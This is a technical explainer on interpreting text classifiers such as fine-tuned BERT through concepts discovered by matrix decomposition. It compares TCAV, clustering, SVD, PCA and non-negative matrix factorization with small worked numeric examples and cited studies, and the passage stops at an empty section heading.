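# Explaining text classifiers with concepts found by matrix decomposition

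## What a concept-based explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, for example "spam" or "not spam". The accurate ones are neural networks, whose internal numbers have no stated meaning. A concept-based explanation describes what such a network does using a few concepts that people already think in. For a classifier of film reviews, the concepts might be "praise for the acting" and "complaints about the plot", each with a number for how strongly it pushes the label towards "positive" or "negative". One family of methods looks for these concepts inside the trained network by collecting its internal numbers for many texts in a matrix and splitting that matrix into a few recurring patterns.

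Film reviews are a common test case. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) tested one such method on the IMDB dataset, which holds 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative.

### From a review to an activation

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a type of network that much of this work explains. It splits a review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special summary token, [CLS], in front of them. In the smaller of the two published versions, every token starts as a list of 768 numbers. Each of twelve layers then recomputes every token's list from the lists of all the tokens, so the summary token's final list can depend on the whole review. The classification step uses only that list. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, with one row of 768 weights per label, to get a score for "positive" and a score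 for "negative". The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

Fine-tuning trains the network on labelled examples, adjusting all its weights to the task. Devlin and colleagues note that before this stage, the summary token's list of numbers is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. After fine-tuning, the list has to contain everything about the review that the label depends on. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) explores ways to add information from other layers and other tokens to this list.

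This final list is an activation: the vector of numbers that a model computes for a text at a chosen layer. Each position in the vector is a neuron. The choice of a layer cuts the model f into an encoder h, which turns a text x into its activation, and a head g, which turns the activation into label scores:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Each row of the activation matrix A holds the activations for one text, with one column per neuron. For 25,000 reviews and 768 neurons, A has 19.2 million entries.

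The same cut works for other kinds of model. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Llama-3-8B, a generative language model prompted to answer with a class name. The head is the model's last operation, which scores the possible next tokens, restricted to the class names, and the encoder is everything before it. Dedicated classifiers are still used, though, largely because they are cheap and fast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts specialized decision models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with half a second to five seconds for a generative model.

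Splitting the classifier close to its output leaves a head simple enough to explain almost completely. But this puts nearly all of BERT's 110 million weights in the encoder, and an explanation of the activation and the head doesn't cover how the encoder computed the activation from the words.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

One obvious way to interpret an activation is to take each neuron separately, find the texts for which it has its highest values, and look for what they share, but the pattern can depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using summary-token activations from a BERT model without fine-tuning. The top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs in questions from the website Quora, dated events in Wikipedia passages, and characters taking things out of pockets and bags in novels.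 For 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

The usual explanation is polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron helps represent several unrelated things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) states the common view that individual neurons in language models very rarely represent a single notion, and that meaningful features are more plausibly patterns across many neurons.

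Some recent work casts doubt on this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control how a language model handles subject-verb agreement. It also finds that neurons describe the model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for replacing neurons with something more readable. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further work in which short descriptions of neurons predict when they respond strongly. These results concern neurons in the interior blocks of language models, not the vector that a classifier's head receives, so they probably don't show that summary-token activations can be interpreted one neuron at a time.

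### Highlighted words and concepts

Attribution, a more established kind of explanation, highlights the words that mattered. A simple version masks each word in turn and measures how much the label's score drops. In "the script drags, but the two leads are superb", the highlight would presumably fall on "superb". This shows the reader where in the text the score came from, but not whether the classifier treats "superb" as praise for the actors or as general enthusiasm, or whether "convincing" in another review affects the score in the same way.

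Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, show the limits of heatmaps with an image classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap marked the influential region but did little to explain the error. Their concept-based method found two patterns, which they interpreted as dirt, common in pictures of the class "shovel", and ski pants, which people typically wear to shovel snow. Each heatmap also covers only one input, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a whole class has to go through the pictures one at a time, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. People also read too much into heatmaps. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cite an experiment in which participants who saw identical heatmaps confidently found evidence for opposite conclusions.

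A concept such as "praise for the acting" covers many reviews that share no particular word, and one can estimate how much it matters to the "positive" class as a whole. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the software library of the same name with a debugging scenario. A developer's emotion classifier makes mistakes even though the highlighted words look sensible. The concepts suggest that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, and further checks show that some data sources number the classes differently. The scenario is not a controlled comparison, but it illustrates a kind of fault that is hard to spot from highlights.

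A concept score does not show which words in a review raised it, so several methods add a later highlighting step to find them. A concept's name is also a person's interpretation of the vector that the method finds. A vector named "praise for the acting" might track any positive word near a proper name.

### Built-in or post-hoc, chosen or discovered

Some models are designed to compute their labels from concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts and then computes its label from those predictions alone. For text, Jourdan and colleagues describe EDUCE, a 2019 model that bases its label only on the presence or absence of concepts it has learned from excerpts, and ConRAT, a 2021 successor with better concepts and accuracy. This approach requires building a new model, which is often less accurate. On a set of beer reviews, ConRAT reached 91.4% accuracy, while an ordinary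 fine-tuned classifier reached 95.2%. That gap overstates the accuracy lost by building concepts in, since the ordinary classifier probably also has a more modern underlying network.

Post-hoc methods analyse a trained model without changing it, so they suit anyone who already has a classifier that works well. Their weakness is that their design does not guarantee that the explanation matches the model, so someone has to test whether it does. All the matrix decompositions in this field are post-hoc.

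Methods also differ in where the concepts come from. In supervised methods, a person has to choose a concept and collect examples of it, so its meaning is known from the start. In unsupervised methods, an algorithm searches the activations for patterns, and people name them afterwards. This can find patterns that nobody expected, but people may be unable to say what a pattern represents.

### From hand-picked concepts to matrix factorization

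The supervised approach came first. Kim and colleagues worked with images, but the recipe carries over to reviews. An analyst gathers sentences that praise the acting, plus a set of random sentences, and runs both through the encoder. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The vector v at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the praise, is the concept activation vector. To see whether the concept matters for a class c, one asks how the head's score for that class changes when the activation moves a tiny step along v:

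S(x) = ∇g_c(h(x)) · v

Here ∇g_c is the gradient of the class score, its rate of change with respect to each neuron. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of texts in the class for which S(x) is above zero. Training on random examples also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

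If a text classifier's head is a single linear layer, its gradient is the same for every review. S(x) then has the same sign for every review, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score shows the direction of a concept's effect but not its size.

The bigger limitation is that the method tests only the concepts people choose. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore automated the search for concepts in a method called ACE. They cut about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, computed an activation for each segment, and grouped the activations by k-means clustering, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres. After removing outliers, they treated each cluster as a concept and ranked the clusters by TCAV score. They concede that a concept is not easy to define precisely, and instead require that its examples be meaningful on their own, resemble one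 another and matter for the prediction.

Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on what to call the concepts. On average, just over half of the participants described a concept with the most frequent word or a synonym of it. An unsupervised search is meant to find concepts that people might not expect, and ACE found some. For the class "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

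Clustering suits reviews poorly because it assigns each one to exactly one cluster, even when a review praises the actors and complains about the plot. Matrix factorization lets an item have several concepts in different amounts. The survey *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) lists clustering and matrix factorization as the two main ways to discover concepts. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced ACE's clustering with factorization for image models, and credited earlier work from 2018 with applying factorization to the activations of such models. In 2023, CRAFT factorized activations from image crops, and COCKATIEL adapted that approach to text.

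### A concept as a direction

Nearly all of these methods assume that a concept is a direction in the space of activations: the further an activation extends along the direction, the more of the concept the text contains. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an activation has three neurons, "praise for the acting" is the direction (2, 0, 1) and "complaints about the plot" is the direction (0, 3, 1). A review with a score of 1.5 on the first concept and 0.5 on the second has the activation

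1.5 · (2, 0, 1) + 0.5 · (0, 3, 1) = (3, 1.5, 2)

The two concept scores separate praise from complaint, which the third neuron's value alone cannot do because that neuron responds to both concepts. If the head's weights for "positive" are (1, −1, 0), the praise adds 3 to the review's score and the complaint subtracts 1.5, giving 1.5.

For many texts at once, the same idea can be written as A ≈ U Wᵀ. Each column of W is a concept direction, each row of U holds one text's concept scores, and the number of concepts k is usually much smaller than the number of neurons. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that clustering also fits this form, with each row of U containing a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and W.

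Directions with a stable meaning seem to exist in BERT, but many hold only locally. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept has a direction that means the same thing everywhere, a dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's texts lie, and a local concept is a cluster with no direction. As a rough test, they checked whether particular words become steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rises. Within a single dataset, this held for roughly a quarter of word-neuron pairs. Only about 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected for unrelated datasets with the same overall rates. Concepts that hold only locally may be good enough for explaining a film-review classifier, but they may not keep their meaning on news articles.

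In the same study, the annotators also looked at top sentences for random directions, and both found a pattern in 82% of the sets, about the same rate as for neurons. Top texts that look coherent are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything. Some researchers treat a concept as a subspace spanned by several directions rather than as a single direction.

### Find, rank, describe

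Once the model has been split, a post-hoc explanation with discovered concepts takes three steps. The first is to find the concepts by decomposing A into scores and directions. The second is to rank them by how much each one changes the head's output, either for one review (local importance) or for a whole class (global importance). Ranking is needed because a decomposition uses only the activations, so a pattern can be prominent and easy for a person to recognise but have almost no effect on the head's output. In the third step, someone describes each concept with typical words, example texts or a short name.

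The steps are largely independent, so a researcher can keep a decomposition and change how the concepts are ranked or described. One step can also fail when the others succeed. For example, an accurate direction is of little help to a reader if its name is misleading. Two standards apply to the finished explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing or natural it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

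## Singular value decomposition: the closest fit with the fewest directions

Finding concepts requires a rule for choosing one set of directions over another. An obvious rule is to fix the number of concepts, k, and choose U and W so that U Wᵀ is as close as possible to the activations A. Singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem exactly. Researchers were already using it in the late 1980s to find themes in tables of word counts.

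### Definition and guarantee

SVD rewrites any matrix as a product of three others:

A = P Σ Qᵀ

The columns of Q, called right singular vectors, are directions in the space of activations. Each has length 1, and they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The columns of P, the left singular vectors, have one entry per text and are also orthogonal with length 1. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To get k concepts, one keeps the k largest singular values and the columns that go with them:

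W = Q_k and U = P_k Σ_k

The concept directions are therefore right singular vectors, and the concept scores are left singular vectors multiplied by singular values. A text's score on a concept is the dot product of its activation with the direction, which is the sum of their neuron-by-neuron products.

The directions can also be defined one at a time. The first is the direction that maximizes the sum of the texts' squared scores, and that sum is σ₁². The second maximizes the same sum among all directions at right angles to the first, giving σ₂², and so on.

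By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, stopping after k directions gives the best possible approximation with k concepts. For every choice of U and W with k columns,

‖A − U Wᵀ‖² ≥ σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. SVD reaches this lower limit, so any other method with the same number of concepts can at best tie with it. The solution is also incremental, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis*: moving from ten concepts to eleven adds a direction and leaves the first ten alone.

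However, the theorem is about the product U Wᵀ, not about the individual columns. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

U Wᵀ = (U R)(R⁻¹ Wᵀ)

so infinitely many other sets of k directions fit the activations equally well. SVD picks one set by requiring right angles and ordering the directions by size. Neither requirement has anything to do with whether a person would recognise the result.

### Three reviews and three neurons

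An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose one review only praises the acting and has activations (2, 1, 0), another only complains about the plot and has activations (0, 1, 2), and a third does both and has activations (2, 2, 2). The third is the sum of the other two, so the natural concept directions are (2, 1, 0) for praise and (0, 1, 2) for complaint.

To find the SVD directions by hand, one computes AᵀA, which has the rows (8, 6, 4), (6, 6, 6) and (4, 6, 8), and looks for vectors that this matrix stretches without turning. It multiplies (1, 1, 1) by 18 and (1, 0, −1) by 4. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, √18 ≈ 4.24 and 2. The third singular value is 0, so two concepts rebuild the matrix perfectly. Scaled to length 1, the directions give these scores:

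| Review | Activation | Score on (1, 1, 1)/√3 | Score on (1, 0, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | (2, 1, 0) | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Complaint only | (0, 1, 2) | 1.73 | −1.41 |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | 3.46 | 0 |

The first concept measures how much praise and complaint a review contains in total. The second contrasts praise with complaint. Neither concept corresponds to a single theme. The zero in the last row is especially misleading because the third review contains both themes at full strength, and they cancel out. A zero on a contrast like this can mean that a review contains both themes equally or that it contains neither.

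With only the first concept, the rebuilt activations are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2). This captures 18 of the 22 units of squared activation, or 82%, but the praise and the complaint have identical rebuilt activations. If the head's weights for "positive" were (1, 0, −1), the original label scores would be 2, −2 and 0, and the rebuilt ones would all be 0, so the concept that contributes most to the fit would have no effect on the label.

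The two natural directions also rebuild the matrix perfectly, but SVD can't return them because its directions must be perpendicular and these meet at about 78 degrees. Even if the first direction were (2, 1, 0), the second would have to be a multiple of (−0.4, 0.8, 2), which is the complaint direction with some of the praise direction subtracted. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which requires all entries in the scores and directions to be non-negative, recovers the two themes from this matrix.

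Contrasts are generally hard to avoid. If every entry of A is positive, all the entries of the first direction have the same sign, so any direction at right angles to it must mix positive and negative entries. Real themes in reviews are also unlikely to be at right angles, since people who complain about the plot often complain about the script too.

### Subtracting the mean: principal component analysis

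Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation from every row and then applies SVD. Its directions therefore describe how texts differ from the average text. In the example, the average is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), and subtracting it keeps the same two directions but reverses their order. The contrast now accounts for 4 of the remaining 6 units of squared variation, and overall activity for 2.

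Measurements of physical objects often produce the same pair of components. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a PCA of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variation and is a weighted average of all the measurements, which they read as overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, which they read as an aspect of shape. A contrast can therefore be interpretable, but one like "praise for the acting minus complaints about the plot" is harder to name than the shape of a tooth.

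PCA also misses whatever all the texts share, because that is part of the average, which PCA subtracts. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head that appears in every picture of the class "dog". PCA might not treat the head as important, even though the classifier may rely on it. Similarly, an analyst who collects only positive reviews might never see a concept for general approval. The problem is smaller when the matrix contains reviews from both classes, since general approval then varies from row to row. Plain SVD keeps what the texts share, though probably mixed into its first direction.

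The variance that PCA maximises can be a poor guide to content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, because of a few extremely large values that can be mostly independent of the input. In one model, their sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A PCA with a single concept could likewise explain nearly all the variance in such a layer and describe almost nothing about the texts.

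This may matter less for the activation that a classifier's head receives. Delisle and Tan found that the first component had a much smaller share of the variance at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B. Checking that share still seems worthwhile before trusting a figure for overall fit.

### Arbitrary signs and dense scores

Multiplying a concept's direction and all its scores by −1 leaves U Wᵀ unchanged, so SVD does not determine which end of a concept is positive. *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) illustrates this with a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every number in the table is positive, but every entry of the first direction MATLAB computed was negative. A second MATLAB routine could give different signs when run twice on the same matrix.

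They propose choosing the sign so that the direction points the same way as most of the data, giving more weight to rows with large scores. This works for the first concept in the three-review example. For the second, the scores 1.41 and −1.41 balance, so the rule doesn't determine a sign. The sign remains arbitrary for the concepts where it matters most to a reader. Someone who describes the contrast by its highest-scoring reviews will see either praise or complaints, depending on which sign the software happens to return. Showing both ends avoids this, but the reader must then understand two things and how they are opposed.

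The scores are also dense, so almost every text has a non-zero score on almost every concept. Fel and colleagues measured this on three image classifiers and found essentially no zero scores with PCA, whereas between 44% and 68% of the scores from NMF were zero. Explaining one review with 20 PCA concepts therefore involves 20 numbers, some of which may only cancel others.

Cancellation causes another problem in layers that end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An approximation from SVD or PCA can contain negative values there, which the encoder could never produce. The head still gives an output for such an activation, but it's unclear how much we can learn from it about the classifier's normal behaviour.

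### Why use SVD anyway

SVD is quick because the directions depend only on AᵀA, which for BERT is a 768 × 768 matrix however many reviews there are. Standard software can also compute just the first few directions of a large matrix.

SVD also accepts negative activations, which NMF does not, so it can be used without changing the classifier. In the doctoral thesis *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) had to add a ReLU inside the classifier's head to obtain a layer without negative values for the NMF-based method COCKATIEL.

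Bro and colleagues note that the decomposition is unique apart from the signs, provided that the singular values are all different. Two researchers with the same activation matrix should therefore get the same concepts. In practice, Jourdan found that the software routine used in the thesis returned different concepts when set to find 18 rather than 20, although in theory the first 18 should be the same.

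Even when a matrix has a unique decomposition, a new sample of texts may give different concepts. When two singular values are close, a small change in the data can rotate their directions a long way. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images and compared the directions, with 0 as the best possible score. PCA scored around 0.4, NMF around 0.16 and k-means clustering below 0.1. Some of PCA's instability could be due to flipped signs, if the comparison did not correct for them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls PCA stable, which is reasonable if it means repeated runs on the same data.

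The gain in fit can also be small. In the same experiments by Fel and colleagues, PCA's relative reconstruction error ranged from 0.54 to 0.73 across networks, against 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF. A better fit does not necessarily make the directions more useful. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, PCA did worse than most alternatives in recent benchmarks on detecting concepts and on steering a model's behaviour, though it beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating information inside a model.

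### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

SVD looks more useful when the aim is to remove information from a text classifier. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) used it to reduce the information about gender in classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Their dataset contains about 440,000 biographies from 28 occupations, each marked as male or female. Neutralising obvious clues in the text, such as first names and pronouns, was not enough, because a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) trained to predict gender was still right 90% of the time, compared with 99% on the original biographies.

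TaCo, short for targeted concept erasure, works on the activations instead:

1. Fine-tune a model to predict occupation, collect the activations just before the head, and split them into 20 concepts with SVD.
2. Train a small neural network to predict gender from the same activations.
3. Measure each concept's importance for gender and for occupation. The measure is the Sobol index, which reflects how much the output varies when the concept's score varies.
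4. Delete the concepts with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance, rebuild the activations from the rest, and train new classifiers on them.

Jourdan reports these accuracies for RoBERTa:

| Activations | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 86.4% |
| One concept removed | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Four concepts removed | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Model trained on biographies without explicit gender clues | 79.8% | 86% |

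Removing a single concept greatly lowered gender accuracy and barely changed occupation accuracy. Removing four did about as well as cleaning the text and retraining the whole model. Occupation accuracy began to fall only after 13 of the 20 concepts were removed. The realistic target for gender accuracy is 62% rather than 50%, because someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender correctly that often.

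The results for 13 concepts suggest that much of the prominent structure SVD finds is unnecessary for predicting the label, or at least duplicated elsewhere.

Jourdan and colleagues interpreted the concepts by masking words and measuring how the concept scores changed, and some had a readable meaning. The first concept in the removal order had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and its main words were explicit gender markers such as "she" and "his". The eighth, at 16% and 12%, was about occupations with a strong gender imbalance, such as dietitian (92.8% women) and software engineer (16.2% women). The nineteenth, at 12% and 33%, was about professors, a large and fairly balanced group. Gender and occupation were less cleanly separated in a second model, DistilBERT, where the top gender concept also contained words about nurses and surgeons.

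Jourdan and colleagues want orthogonal directions because, they argue, no model can then recover the information they delete. That claim is too strong if it is about gender as a whole. Orthogonality prevents a weighted sum of the remaining scores from reproducing the deleted ones, but it doesn't rule out more complicated relationships, and several concepts can contain information about gender. The 79.4% accuracy after four removals shows that plenty of this information was left. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may mix gender and occupation so thoroughly that removing the information about gender damages the information about occupation.

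The experiment also gives only indirect evidence of how the original classifier's head used the information in the activations, because the researchers trained new classifiers after each removal. The accuracies of these new classifiers show only what information the activations contain.

TaCo also compares SVD with PCA. In the paper, PCA removed gender slightly more effectively than SVD. In the thesis, SVD was slightly better as long as occupation accuracy stayed high, so the difference is probably minor. The methods differed more in readability. The same word-masking procedure gave sensible results for SVD but nothing coherent for PCA, which is surprising because the two methods differ only in whether they subtract the mean. The researchers judged readability by reading examples themselves, so this is weak support for choosing SVD over PCA, although earlier user studies on images also favoured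 NMF over PCA.

### Finding unusual training examples

Concept scores can also help check a dataset. In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied SVD to a late layer of an image classifier, using 1% of the ImageNet training images. They ranked the directions by combining each image's score with the gradient of the class output along the direction. The top concepts were fairly easy to recognise, as 30 participants found the odd one out among five images 88% of the time.

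They then flagged images with unusually high or low scores on these concepts to look for wrong labels and confounding factors (features that could mislead the model). The flagged images included drawings among photographs, very blurred pictures, and a picture with both a shovel and a lawn mower, for which either label would be correct. An analyst could do the same with reviews, since the procedure needs only an activation matrix and a head.

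The flagged images were slightly harder for the classifier. On the training images, its accuracy was 90% for flagged images and 93% for the rest. Its accuracy was 92% on images flagged by a random neuron or a random direction, about two percentage points higher than on those flagged by the SVD concepts. The method flagged 22% of 1,000 validation images, and the classifier's accuracy was 73% on these and 78% on the others. With only about 220 flagged images, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

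## Non-negative matrix factorization: concepts that only add up

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) drops SVD's requirement that directions meet at right angles and forbids negative numbers instead. For a fixed number of concepts k, it solves

minimise ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where the inequalities apply to every entry. A text either lacks a concept or contains a positive amount of it, and a concept can raise a neuron's value but never lower it. Nothing cancels when the concepts add up to a rebuilt activation.

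For the three reviews, NMF returns the two themes that SVD could not:

| Review | Activation | Score on (2, 1, 0) | Score on (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint only | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The error is zero, as it is for SVD with two concepts. A zero score now means the review lacks the theme, and the review with both themes scores 1 on each.

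NMF can need more concepts than SVD to rebuild a matrix exactly. Suppose four reviews have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). SVD needs only three concepts, because the first and last reviews have the same sum as the middle two, but NMF needs four. The non-negative rank of a matrix is the smallest number of concepts NMF needs to rebuild it exactly. This number is hard enough to determine that *Heuristics for Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) uses search algorithms to form conjectures about it.

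NMF also differs from SVD in that adding a concept can change the earlier ones. With one concept, the best direction for the three reviews is (1, 1, 1), but with two concepts that direction disappears. An analyst who moves from ten concepts to eleven may have to name all of them again.

### Why the concepts tend to be parts

Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung argued for NMF in their 1999 paper, *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. According to *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), Lee and Seung showed that the constraints encourage additive representations made of parts. In images, the parts can be eyes and noses.

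The reason is that NMF's concepts cannot cancel each other. For example, SVD's first direction, (1, 1, 1), mixes praise and complaint. Any positive score on it would add activity to the third neuron of the praise-only review, where the true value is zero. SVD removes the excess with a second concept that is negative at that neuron, but NMF cannot. In an exact factorization, a concept with a positive score on a text must be zero at every neuron where the text's activation is zero. This pushes the directions towards patterns that occur on their own and many scores to exactly zero.

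NMF only tends to separate concepts, and whether it does depends on the data. If every review that praises the acting praises the photography just as much, a single direction fits both, and separating them doesn't improve the fit. The argument for separation also relies on zeros in the activations. Without them, a mixed direction may not increase the reconstruction error.

### When there is only one answer

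*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes a set of directions by its concept cone, which contains every activation the directions can produce with non-negative scores. An exact NMF needs a cone wide enough to contain every text's activations but narrow enough that its edges have no negative entries.

In the three-review example, only one cone meets both conditions. The activations lie in a plane, and every point in that plane has the form

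a · (2, 1, 0) + b · (0, 1, 2) = (2a, a + b, 2b)

This has a negative entry if either a or b is negative, so the cone can't be wider than the one between (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). It can't be narrower either, because two of the reviews lie on its edges. The answer is therefore unique, apart from the order and scale of the concepts.

Now replace the first two reviews with (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). Each contains both themes, in different proportions. The old directions still fit perfectly, but these two reviews can also serve as directions themselves:

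| Activation | Scores on (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | Scores on (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (2, 3, 4) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Both factorizations have zero error, and so do infinitely many between them. A preference for zeros isn't enough to choose between the two, because one has zeros in the directions and the other has them in the scores.

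The choice of factorization changes what a reader learns about the classifier. With head weights of (1, 0, −1) for "positive", the review (4, 3, 2) gets a label score of 2. Both factorizations give this score correctly, but in the first, praise adds 4 and complaint subtracts 2, while in the other, a single concept adds 2 and nothing counts against the review.

When k equals the rank of the matrix, the exact factorization is unique up to reordering and rescaling the concepts if each concept has a text that contains it alone and a neuron that responds to it alone. Any other exact solution has the form U R and R⁻¹ Wᵀ for some invertible matrix R. The single-concept texts force R to be non-negative, and the single-concept neurons force R⁻¹ to be non-negative. A non-negative matrix whose inverse is also non-negative can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

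Real activations probably never meet these conditions exactly, but an analyst can make pure texts more common by cutting reviews into pieces. Jourdan and colleagues factorize whole texts or sentences, depending on the dataset, and look for excerpts long enough to express an idea but short enough to contain only one. Pure neurons are harder to obtain because of polysemanticity.

The scale of each concept's scores is arbitrary even when the factorization is otherwise unique, because doubling a direction and halving its scores leaves U Wᵀ unchanged. A score of 3 on one concept therefore does not necessarily indicate a stronger presence than a score of 1 on another. Jourdan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each score only with others on the same concept. They found that explanations were easy to interpret when they counted a concept as present if its score was in the top 10% for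 that concept.

### Multiplicative updates and where they get stuck

There is no general formula for the best U and W, so software starts from a guess and improves it. One standard algorithm alternates between two multiplicative updates:

U ← U ⊙ (A W) / (U Wᵀ W)

W ← W ⊙ (Aᵀ U) / (W Uᵀ U)

Here ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. In the update for U, the numerator is the dot product of each text's true activation with each direction, and the denominator is the same product for the rebuilt activation. If the rebuilt activation is too weak along a direction, the ratio is above 1 and the score rises, and if it is too strong, the score falls. The ratios are never negative, so the entries of U and W can't become negative. No step increases the error.

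For example, suppose the directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and the current scores for the review (2, 2, 2) are 1 and 2. The rebuilt activation is (2, 3, 4), with a squared error of 5. The true activation has a dot product of 6 with each direction, while the rebuilt one has 7 and 11. Multiplying each score by the ratio of its true to rebuilt dot product gives 1 · 6/7 ≈ 0.86 and 2 · 6/11 ≈ 1.09, which reduces the error to about 0.12. Another step gives scores of 0.96 and 1.04.

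This works well because the directions are fixed, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. When U and W change together, the algorithm can instead settle on a local optimum, which no small change can improve even though a very different solution would fit better.

Multiplicative updates can also stall for simpler reasons. An entry that starts at zero stays at zero, because multiplication can't change it. If two concepts start with the same direction and scores, they receive the same updates and never separate. On the three-review matrix, two concepts that start this way both end as (1, 1, 1), with a squared error of 4, even though zero error is possible.

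As a precaution, analysts usually run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error. *Heuristics for Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* compares two such multi-start strategies, combined with various ways to choose the starting points. Restarts help with local optima, but they don't make the factorization unique. On the altered matrix, different starts can return different concepts, all with zero error, so an analyst should compare the runs' concepts as well as their errors.

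NMF also takes more computation than SVD. To score a new text, SVD needs only one dot product per concept, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimization problem with W fixed. When Poché and colleagues tested between 3 and 500 concepts in *ConSim*, some NMF runs with many concepts timed out.

### Negative activations in text models

A more basic obstacle is that NMF can't represent negative activations, which many layers in text models produce. Each layer of BERT, for example, ends with a normalization step that centres a token's activations near zero and then applies a learned rescaling, so many of them are negative.

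*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that adjusting activations to make them non-negative before the factorization may distort their structure. In the example, adding 2 to every activation turns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) into (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4), the pair without a unique answer. The shift removes the zeros that identified the themes. Setting negative values to zero keeps some zeros but discards information that the head may use.

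The alternative is to change the classifier, as Jourdan and colleagues did for COCKATIEL. They put a ReLU after the only hidden layer in RoBERTa's classification head and factorized the activations there. The hidden layer then counts as part of the encoder, and the head is just the output layer.

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues did much the same with DistilBERT and T5. They inserted a ReLU just before the layer they studied, then fine-tuned the models for the task. They also kept versions without the ReLU, but could not apply NMF to those or to Llama-3-8B, which they used without fine-tuning.

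### Whether the method is still post-hoc

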